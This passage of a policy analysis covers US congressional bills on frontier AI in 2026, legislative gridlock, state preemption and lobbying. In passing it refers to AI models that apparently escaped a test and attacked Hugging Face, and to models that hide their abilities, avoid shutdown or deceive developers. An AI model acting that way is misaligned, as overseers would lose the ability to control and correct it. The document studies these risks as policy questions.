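In both cases, documents mattered more than speeches. The AI hearings of 2026 produced useful expert testimony, but most of the new facts about OpenAI's incident came from reports by OpenAI and by investigators whose access the company controlled. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) argues for an inquiry into systemic failures that leads to meaningful regulation. Such an inquiry would need the logs that Casar requested but did not get. Democrats will take over the committees of both chambers in January 2027, and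 their chairs will be able to subpoena those logs.

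## Where the bills come from and what they would do

The committee chairs who take over in January 2027 will have many AI bills to choose from, though the number depends on what counts as an AI bill. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tracked more than 150 bills on AI policy in the Congress of 2023–24, none of which became law. Stanford's AI Index searches more broadly, for bills that mention AI, and found 181 in 2023 alone, more than twice as many as the year before.

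The total for 2025–26 isn't final, because members can introduce bills until this Congress ends on 3 January. The category is also very loose. The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), compiled by the law firm Steptoe, includes bills on AI-generated material in federal officials' publications, AI scams and sports betting. The bills' progress is more informative than their number. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

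### What has become law

The best-known AI law of this Congress, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The law does not address frontier AI, and a strict count might not include it as an AI law because it also covers ordinary photographs.

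Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2024. One of its main advocates was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager who was 14 when a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. The Senate passed the bill that December, but the House did not take it up in time, so the sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate then passed it without objection, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. President Trump, whose wife Melania had campaigned for the bill, signed it on 19 May.

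Civil liberties groups warned that the 48-hour deadline would lead websites to delete lawful material, but few members wanted to vote against a bill meant to help victims. Several large technology companies supported the bill, which assigned enforcement to an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission, and required nothing of the companies that develop image generators. A bill on frontier AI has none of these advantages. Its victims are mostly hypothetical, it usually requires a new regulator, and the companies it would restrict are the ones with the most expertise.

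Most other AI measures have become law as parts of the annual defence authorisation, a must-pass bill. In the act passed in December 2023, Congress told the Pentagon to pay outsiders for finding flaws in the AI models it uses. The next year's act included a statement that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a weaker version of what Rep. Ted Lieu had proposed after ChatGPT's release. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AI that might match human abilities in all areas, and restricted American investment in Chinese AI.

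Apart from the investment rules, these measures mainly instruct a department that the defence committees already supervise, so Congress could pass them without deciding how the government should treat OpenAI or Anthropic. The investment rules restrict private companies, but they are aimed at China, which both parties want to compete with. Counts of bills exclude most of this, because when Congress copies a provision into a defence act, the original bill is still counted as a failure.

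### Two bills in two days

House members introduced two major bills on frontier AI on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They were the first bills to follow it. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, by Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence 51 days after the disclosure.

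Both pairs of sponsors had a head start. Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft on 4 June. The sponsors' guide to the July bill, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), has 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, in its file name. A draft of the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is time-stamped the following morning. Its definitions are numbered 1 to 22, but the rest of the text refers to them by letter, so "subsection (v)" has to mean definition 22. Presumably an earlier version had lettered definitions and nobody had time to update the references.

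The history of the AI Kill Switch Act is less clear. In June, Moran had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, and the new bill also requires such reports. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, names two incidents that prompted the new bill, the attack on Hugging Face and the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The shutdown came first and was already a reason to write a law giving the government a more suitable power. The House employs professional drafters who can produce a short bill in two days, so Lieu and Moran may have written part of it after the disclosure.

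Other proposals from that week also predated the disclosure. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) notes that Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had already proposed that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before their release. On 23 July, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill to let AI companies share information about security threats. Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also offered a similarly titled measure as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill. The Congressional Record lists that amendment among those filed but not yet debated.

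### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The June draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, was partly a collection of existing bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that it included provisions from bipartisan bills on cybersecurity, fraud, education, whistleblowers and the energy use of data centres. One of these bills, which senators first introduced in 2024, would give a permanent legal basis to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

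The draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report accidents and undergo outside audits. It would also have overridden many state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but harmful on balance because of its effect on state law.

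By July, Obernolte and Trahan had dropped most of the additions and kept the part about frontier AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, compares the two versions. Under the July bill, developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. The bill would also cover companies with little or no revenue, which the draft had left out. The commentary's example is Safe Superintelligence, which is valued at $32 billion and has told the public almost nothing about its work. The sponsors also narrowed the bill's effect on state law to audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks.

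Under the June draft, an attorney general could ask a court to block a model that an auditor had found too dangerous, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The July bill's biggest addition is an emergency power that lets the commerce secretary suspend a model directly, including one that a company uses only internally. A first order lasts 45 days and a final order 90, and the company can demand a hearing at which the secretary has to justify the decision. No other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

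The summer's dispute over the Commerce Department's use of export law is at least as likely as OpenAI's incident to explain this power, since the bill both provides a procedure for stopping a model and limits who can use it. The sponsors' summary describes the power, so if the date in its file name is right, they had added it by the day of the disclosure. Hugging Face had published its own account of the attack about five days earlier, but did not attribute it to OpenAI's models.

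Some of the new wording came from the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists several differences between the June draft and the frontier AI laws of California and New York. The draft had a revenue test for all developers, did not require the damage in a catastrophe to come from a single incident, and left out models that deceive their developers. In July the sponsors adopted the states' approach on all three points. The clause on deception is almost word for word the one in California's law of September 2025. The threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ computing operations in training, goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order.

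Trahan published a summary of another version of the bill on 19 November, 16 days after the midterm elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that this version contains no binding federal safety standards and no longer displaces stronger state laws. Obernolte, who led the original bill, has not formally joined this one, although Trahan says they are still talking. The July bill had three sponsors from each party, so a change that made it more attractive to Democrats may have lost it its Republican sponsors, at least for now.

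### Does a crisis choose among existing proposals?

Kingdon's account implies that legislators responding to a crisis mainly choose from proposals people have already written. The crisis in July plainly gave members of Congress a reason to introduce bills that were nearly ready. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill on evaluating AI models is an even clearer example, because the two senators introduced it in September 2025, more than six months before the first shock of 2026. A year later, they were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on it (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

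Some of the bills were new, however. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. Rep. George Whitesides's office describes it as a direct response to the open letter that AI company employees signed in July. The SAFE AI Act, published in outline on 19 November, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, a proposal few members of Congress would have publicly backed a year earlier.

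The shocks seem to have changed how much sponsors were willing to ask for, but the basic requirements for plans, audits and incident reports stayed much the same. However, two of the strongest proposals appeared soon after the Democrats' midterm victory rather than soon after any particular AI event. Their sponsors were probably preparing for the next Congress.

The strict form of the claim is about which proposals become law, and no frontier AI bill has become law. For now we can only see which proposals members introduce. That is a much weaker kind of selection, because introducing a bill takes little effort and rival bills can coexist for years.

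### The companies' part in drafting

One of the main ideas in the FRONTIER Act came partly from the AI industry. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire them. Governments would set the goals, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of meeting them.

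The FRONTIER Act calls its verifiers independent verification organisations. Fathom, a non-profit, promoted a related scheme in California in 2025. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, endorsed the bill in a statement that Capitol Releases published, arguing that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology but a competitive market of verifiers could. His support is unsurprising given Fathom's work in California, and it also fits Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs.

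Anthropic went further and wrote a whole bill. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that its wording on this point was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

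The objection about courts is serious, because under Anthropic's draft a model could have kept running while the government gathered evidence and waited for a judge. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards. But the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan also relied on the courts, so Anthropic was asking for something two members of Congress had recently thought reasonable. A court also protects companies from a government that wants to punish them for political reasons, and Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Defense Department.

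The licence is harder to defend. A developer that can hire any evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one, and Clark's own 2019 proposal relied on licensing to prevent this.

Companies know things that congressional staff need to know, such as how the companies test models and which rules are workable. It is normal for people a law would affect to send Congress suggested text, and the Canary Institute planned to send the FRONTIER Act's sponsors its own list of corrections. The confidentiality is more troubling, because outsiders could not criticise Anthropic's draft until someone leaked it, and Anthropic agreed to change part of it within days of its publication.

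In September Schiff wrote that he was glad the largest companies were "clamoring for regulation". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) he singled out independent monitors inside AI companies as especially promising. He and the companies may well agree that there should be a law, but the October draft shows that the law's effect would depend heavily on who licenses the monitors and what happens when they find a problem.

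### Six bills compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Not established" means that the date on which the duties would begin is unclear.

| Bill | Date | Sponsors | Main power | Who tests or checks models | When it would start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill | Introduced September 2025 | One Republican, one Democrat | The Energy Department runs an evaluation programme, and developers that don't take part can't release their models | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Programme within 90 days of enactment |
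| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July 2026 | One Democrat, one Republican | The homeland security secretary can order a company to slow or shut down a model | No testing scheme at its centre. Companies report incidents | Not established |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft 4 June, introduced 23 July, revised 19 November 2026 | Three Republicans and three Democrats in July. Trahan, a Democrat, leads the revision without a Republican | The commerce secretary can suspend a dangerous model | Licensed private verifiers | In the July text, main rules within 180 days and safety plans after about a year |
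| Proposed ban on superintelligence | Announced September 2026 | Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and one Democrat | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development until a regulator has set safety rules | The regulator would set the rules | Not established |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Schiff, a Democrat | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Not established |
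| SAFE AI Act | Outline 19 November 2026, then a discussion draft | Two Democrats, one Republican | The commerce secretary can block a model, and CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies | Emergency powers almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the simplest penalty, at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says this would hurt even the largest companies, but that seems doubtful. The FRONTIER Act's top category starts at $5 billion of revenue over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would take 22% of the revenue of a company at that threshold, but about 2% for one ten times as large. The Energy Department could charge more than the minimum.

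The AI Kill Switch Act allows fines of up to $20 million a day. It generally covers models developed with at least $100 million of computing power by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Possible triggers include at least ten deaths, damage of at least $100 million, and attempts by a model to hide its abilities or avoid shutdown. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing a Senate bill on the same idea.

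The FRONTIER Act sets a higher threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The verifiers have to decide whether a developer has reduced this risk enough. Under the July text, that means the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

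The test is surprisingly permissive. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer expects it to produce $100 billion in benefits. The expected loss is only $10 billion, so on a literal reading the model passes easily. A verifier could reject the developer's estimate of the benefits, but the bill gives that estimate a lot of weight. The shared belief in AI's enormous benefits that Leach described could therefore determine how much danger the law accepts.

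Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three newest proposals because the government itself would test models, both before companies used them internally and before release. Developers would also be liable if their models harmed others through actions the developers did not intend. The sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs's office calls the bill a floor that states can build on.

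Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. That seems a little generous, since Sanders and Casar had proposed an outright pause two months earlier. But the SAFE AI Act is more practical, because it would let CAISI set limits for particular developers and require human oversight of AI research. In effect, CAISI could forbid a company from fully automating that research.

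Government testers need staff and expertise that CAISI may not have. The *Washington Examiner* article on the June draft defends private verifiers by arguing that adequate tests for frontier models don't exist yet, so several organisations should compete to develop them. This is a reasonable argument for paying outsiders to invent tests, but a less convincing one for letting companies choose their own verifiers. The July bill tries to address that problem with conflict-of-interest rules and yearly reports on whether the verifiers are still independent.

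### Would the bills have helped?

Under the July FRONTIER Act, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. If the 72-hour reporting period had started with OpenAI's internal security alert of 27 June, the government would have known about the incident by 30 June, three weeks before the public did. This provision addresses the incident better than anything else in the bill, but it works only if a company recognises what its alerts mean, and OpenAI apparently didn't.

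The Canary Institute commentary notes that the officials who received such a report could not demand documents or testimony. The bill also provides no money for the new office. A duty to report escapes could also encourage a developer to train its models to hide them, which would reduce the number of reports without making anyone safer. The duty would still be a large improvement on the present, when Casar has to ask OpenAI for facts and hope for an answer.

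Anthropic's incidents would have been harder to classify. The July text defines 22 terms but not "loss of control". Because Anthropic's models had no barrier to break, the company's lawyers could have argued that it never lost control. The rule on reporting cyber incidents has taken years partly because of disputes over what companies must report, so Congress has good reason to define the term in the bill.

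The powers to shut down a model fit the July events less well than the sponsors suggest. OpenAI could have stopped its own test at any time without a federal order, but it needed to understand what was happening. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act probably would not have applied, because nothing suggests that the attack threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in property. The AI Kill Switch Act covers loss of control without that much damage, so the homeland security secretary could probably have used it. Such powers would matter more in an incident that lasted longer or that the developer refused to stop.

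A rule requiring tests before public release would have done little to prevent the attack, since the attack took place during a test and one of the models had not been released. The SAFE AI Act deals with this by requiring tests before internal use, but someone would still have to run the first dangerous test. Warner said the incident showed why government agencies should take part in secure testing. He may be right, although a government evaluator could also misconfigure a network.

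Rules on release fit Mythos Preview much better. No law obliged Anthropic to withhold the model from general release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the MONITOR Act would apply to the next developer with a similar model, and that developer might be less careful. But both depend on defining which models are advanced enough to need checking. The July FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold for computing power but not lower it, although developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. A high threshold would also miss the weaker models that Sandra Joyce testified can do similar work.

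The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would have helped Hugging Face more than any other provision. A developer would have to pay for its agents' unintended actions even if nobody had told them to act, which would avoid the problem of proving intent that Paul Ohm had raised with senators. The rule would also give companies a financial reason to watch their tests more closely, whether or not a government inspector was present.

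The employees who spoke out in September mostly feared where the technology is heading, and no test of a single model would settle those fears. The ban on superintelligence and the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth respond to them directly. Obernolte and Trahan, however, dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections from the July FRONTIER Act. The bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee who did.

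Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would not take effect until July 2028, even if it became law on the first day of the new Congress. The draft appeared only eight months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

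## What stops a bill after a shock

By mid-September 2026, Congress had several bills on frontier AI, some with sponsors from both parties, and employees of the leading AI companies were publicly asking for regulation. The House then left Washington for about seven weeks without voting on any of the bills. Political scientists usually start explaining such failures by counting votes, and that explains part of this one.

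### The pivot model

Keith Krehbiel developed the best-known version of this explanation in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). Magazinnik, summarising it in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, describes gridlock as Congress's persistent failure to pass major laws that majorities seem to prefer to existing policy. Krehbiel argues that the decisive vote on a bill usually belongs to the "pivot", the lawmaker whose vote ends a filibuster or overrides a veto. He therefore thinks divided government, which people often blame for gridlock, makes little difference.

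If all 100 senators lined up from the one who wants the strictest AI law to the one who wants the weakest, the median senator would be in the middle, the filibuster pivot 60th and the override pivot 67th. The median senator either proposes a bill or keeps the status quo. The filibuster pivot then decides whether the bill gets a final vote. If the president vetoes it, the override pivot decides whether it becomes law anyway. This model leaves out the House.

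Suppose we measure strictness on a scale where 0 is the status quo of no federal rule. Each player accepts any bill that is no farther from their ideal than the status quo is. A president whose ideal is 1 therefore accepts anything up to 2, because 0 and 2 are equally far from 1.

| Player | Ideal before the shock | Strictest acceptable law | Ideal after the shock | Strictest acceptable law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
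| President | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Override pivot | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Filibuster pivot | 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Median senator | 6 | 12 | 7 | 14 |

The median senator wants a law with a strictness of 6, and the filibuster pivot would just about accept it. But the president would veto it, and the override pivot accepts nothing above 3. The strictest law that can pass is therefore a 3, and the Senate has to override a veto to pass it.

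If a shock moves every senator up by 1 and leaves the president unmoved, the limit rises from 3 to 5, a large effect for a modest change of opinion. But the limit would stay at 3 if the shock persuaded everyone except the president and the 34 least willing senators. Moving only the president, from 1 to 3, would raise the limit to 6, which is what the median senator wanted before the shock.

Passing a law before the shock can also block a stricter one afterward. Suppose the Senate passes the law at 3 before the shock, so that 3 becomes the status quo. After the shock, the override pivot is at 2.5 and finds the law slightly too strict, so nothing stricter can pass. If the Senate had waited until after the shock, it could have had a law at 5.

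Krehbiel's model also predicts that successful bills will have large, usually bipartisan majorities. Solender gives three examples from the Congress of 2021–22, major laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that got 69, 64 and 65 votes in the Senate. This is weak support, since almost any bill that can be filibustered needs 60 votes. Statistical tests on postwar laws are more informative and give the model qualified support. Senators rarely used the filibuster before the 1970s, and the filibuster pivot explains little in that period. The veto pivot matters mainly when the president has enough public backing.

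In the example, a mild law passes even before the shock. Congress passed none in 2026, so either the president and at least 34 senators wanted no law at all, or something outside the model blocked one. *Anticipating unilateralism* (Foster 2020) suggests one possible obstacle. Members who expect the president to act alone may willingly give up authority to avoid attacks from voters and interest groups.

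### Leaders, committees and the calendar

The model assumes that the median senator can propose a bill at any time. In practice, the majority party's leaders decide what reaches the floor. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that these leaders use this control mainly to block bills that most of their party dislikes.

A leader may even block a bill that he or she would accept as law, for fear of how it might be amended. Suppose the Senate's majority leader is at 1, like the president in the example, and would accept a law at 2. On the floor, senators could amend the bill up to 3, and the leader would rather have no law than that. After the shock, they could amend it up to 5. A shock that moves the members but not their leader gives the leader more reason to keep the subject off the floor. This problem arises mainly in the Senate, because the Speaker can usually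 prevent amendments on the House floor.

A majority of House members can force a vote on a bill by signing a discharge petition, but only after the bill has spent 30 days in committee, not counting days when the House doesn't meet. The two frontier AI bills introduced on 23 July had not reached 30 days when the House left in September.

Committees are another obstacle. The main bills would give power to the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce. Different committees oversee these departments, so choosing a regulator also means choosing which chairs gain influence. *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (Boudreaux, 2026) reported in August that no federal framework had got out of committee in either chamber. Leaders of both parties had also responded coolly to a bipartisan proposal in June, indicating that they wanted something more robust than a piecemeal approach.

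Several Democrats want a new committee on AI. In a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) suggested a select committee. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, prefers a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Ted Lieu has privately proposed a select committee in the House. Brien McMahon's special committee on atomic energy is an encouraging precedent, but it had the power to write a bill, which many select committees lack. Hickenlooper wrote that his would "complement" the existing committees. Such a committee would attract attention and probably little resistance from other chairs, but those chairs would still control the bills. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating the quickest way to establish rules.

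Hickenlooper sent his letter to Van Hollen and to Chuck Schumer, who ran the closed AI forums of 2023. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call those forums a consequential mistake and want the next leader to work in public.

Congress also had little time. When OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Duball (2026) counted 33 days left in the year on which both chambers were due to work. Congress was already behind, partly because of a dispute unrelated to AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that House leaders had cancelled votes on 30 June because rebellious Republicans were holding up the defence authorisation to get a voter ID law that Trump wanted.

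### September 2026

On 2 September House Republican leaders were denying rumours that they would go home early. *House Republicans may stick around* (Wu, 2026) reported that they wanted to finish must-pass bills such as the defence authorisation and did not plan to work on AI.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic six days later led to a burst of cooperation between the parties. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer". Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a group of members to work on a federal framework and bring small AI businesses into the discussion. But Stanciuc reported that the main Senate proposals had no timetable for a vote.

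House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, told CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that 107 House Democrats asked Johnson on 16 September to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead. *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that the House went home early and would not return until after the midterms.

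Lack of time doesn't fully explain this. On the day of the Democrats' letter, Broadband Breakfast reported, the House passed a bill that would make state regulators consider a standard under which data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need. The bill places no limits on AI models, so House leaders could respond to voters' worries about electricity bills without regulating the companies' technology.

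The Democrats' request was also partly a campaign message. All 107 signers were Democrats, and they were asking Republicans to give up seven weeks of campaigning. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) quotes members who wanted the recess delayed but admitted that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI. Even if Johnson had agreed, a bill would have needed at least 13 Republican votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, and Republicans would have had to contradict their president just before an election.

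Nobody knows how many would have done so. By refusing to hold votes, leaders also kept anyone from finding out where the pivots were.

### Divided parties and agreeable voters

AI doesn't divide Congress neatly by party. Republicans Hawley, John Kennedy and Nathaniel Moran have worked on bills that Trump and Johnson evidently didn't want to hurry. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes a split on the right between technology investors who want little regulation and populists who distrust large technology companies.

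Democrats mostly agree that Congress should act, but they differ on how far to go. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* describes a push by Bernie Sanders and other progressives for regulation and public ownership. Senator Hickenlooper wants to promote competition and open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He also asked the next leader to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves. Such a ban would be hard to enforce on models that anyone can modify, so Congress might have to choose even between one senator's goals.

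The public seems much less divided. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. But like the show of hands at Schumer's first forum, the poll doesn't measure how much people want. In the model's terms, nearly everyone wants something above 0, but a person who wants 1 gives the same answer as a person who wants 6.

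In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so many voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. If that's right, a member of Congress could probably have voted against a frontier AI bill without losing their seat over it.

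### The fight over state laws

The pivot model puts every proposal on a single scale. Preemption doesn't fit on it easily, because one lawmaker may want strict federal rules but leave states free to go further, while another may accept moderate federal rules mainly to get rid of the state ones.

State laws also change the starting point. Suppose the laws of California and other states already hold the largest companies to a strictness of 2. A federal law at 1.5 that displaced them would loosen the rules, so the median senator, at 6, would reject it. The president and the override pivot would reject anything above 2. No bill can pass, although all four players want to change the law. Krehbiel calls the range of policies that no bill can change the "gridlock interval". In this example, it runs from 1.5 to at least 6.

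In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. But the Byrd rule keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of such bills. In The Markup (2025), Gus Rossi of the Omidyar Network, which funds public-interest AI projects, said the rule made the moratorium very unlikely to get through the Senate. Republican senators tried to satisfy the rule by making the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money.

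Jay Obernolte defended the moratorium in the House. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he argued that state legislators "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks" and so get in the way of a national law. He blamed them for the failure of a federal privacy bill the year before. Democrats replied that states act only when Congress fails to.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes its collapse to lost support within the majority party, as Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative members, rallied against it. The vote overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. A few months later, its supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the defence authorisation.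 In December, Trump signed an order challenging state AI laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* points out that the order went against voters in both Democratic and Republican states, from California to South Dakota.

Since then, supporters of preemption in Congress have asked for less and less. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their proposal between June and July 2026. None of the three main bills in early December would displace stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

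Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, worries that a dispute over whether to override state AI laws could sink a federal bill whose other parts have broad support. Knapp, who works for an advocacy group that supports state regulation, reports that more than 250 state lawmakers opposed federal efforts to override their laws. Supporters of those efforts say that companies can't be expected to follow 50 different sets of rules. Knapp replies that a few states are setting what amounts to a national standard, with Illinois building on the laws of California and New York. His reply is stronger for frontier AI than for AI in general, because states could easily write 50 different versions of one of his own examples, a New York law on AI-generated performers in advertisements.

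On 16 September 2026 a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation sent the Senate's leaders a letter setting out minimum conditions for a federal law (ARI, 2026). These included that the government set binding safety standards and that weaker federal laws not replace strong state ones. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act meets the condition on state laws but has no binding federal standards.

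Dropping preemption satisfies most of these critics, but it also removes what many companies and Republicans most wanted from a federal law. In early December, the three bills had one Republican backer among them.

### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies and investors don't all want the same thing. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate, and by 6 November, according to Gage, those focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the elections. Groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that favour more regulation spent $44.4 million.

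The largest network on the industry's side, Leading the Future, got $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports binding rules for frontier AI. Each network backed candidates in both parties.

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it chose. The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of its Republicans lost. Two other groups that campaign against the AI industry's influence targeted ten candidates between them, all of whom lost. Gage warns that most of these targets were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, so it is hard to tell what the money achieved. A Democratic wave would produce much the same results without any of these groups.

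Campaign spending can also matter without changing who wins, if members avoid a subject for fear of attack ads. Hashim thinks members will now be less afraid of the industry's groups. That seems right for now, though Leading the Future still had more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028.

Opponents of a bill have an advantage over its supporters because they can stop it at any one of several stages. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that existing policy usually stayed in place and that the side with more money did not reliably win. This suggests that the many stages of lawmaking help opponents of AI bills at least as much as their budgets do.

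Companies can also influence the outcome by supporting a bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the company's leaked draft could have closed the policy window and prevented stronger regulation later. The pivot example supports this worry, because a law at 3 blocked a later law at 5. The example is not evidence of what Anthropic intended, and the same objection applies to any moderate bill.

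### The case for waiting

Magazinnik notes that gridlock is "not necessarily a bad thing". AI is changing quickly, so a law based on this year's incidents may not suit next year's models. The companies' accounts of the July incidents changed within weeks. In 1977, Congress avoided passing a strict law on gene splicing that would soon have looked unnecessary.

Trump's post in September added an argument about competition. He wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, and that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history. Johnson's warning about innovation is similar. If AI produces new medicines or cheaper goods, slowing it down delays those benefits.

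Waiting helps only if Congress uses the time to learn and can then act quickly enough. The record after ChatGPT is discouraging. *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) describes two years in which there was unusual agreement that something had to be done, but no comprehensive law passed. The center campaigned for AI legislation, but its description of the outcome is accurate.

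The delay after a law passes also matters. If Congress took 360 days to pass a law, as it did with the Atomic Energy Act, and the main rules took effect 18 months later, as in the SAFE AI Act, the rules would come about two and a half years after the shock. Waiting for clear evidence of danger before starting is very risky if the danger could grow substantially in that time.

Uncertainty is a good reason not to write detailed technical standards into a statute, but it makes little sense to delay a duty to report incidents until we know more, because the reports would reduce the uncertainty. An expiry date would ease the fear of getting stuck with a bad law. In the pivot example, it would return the status quo to 0, and senators who had changed their minds since the first law could then pass a stricter one.

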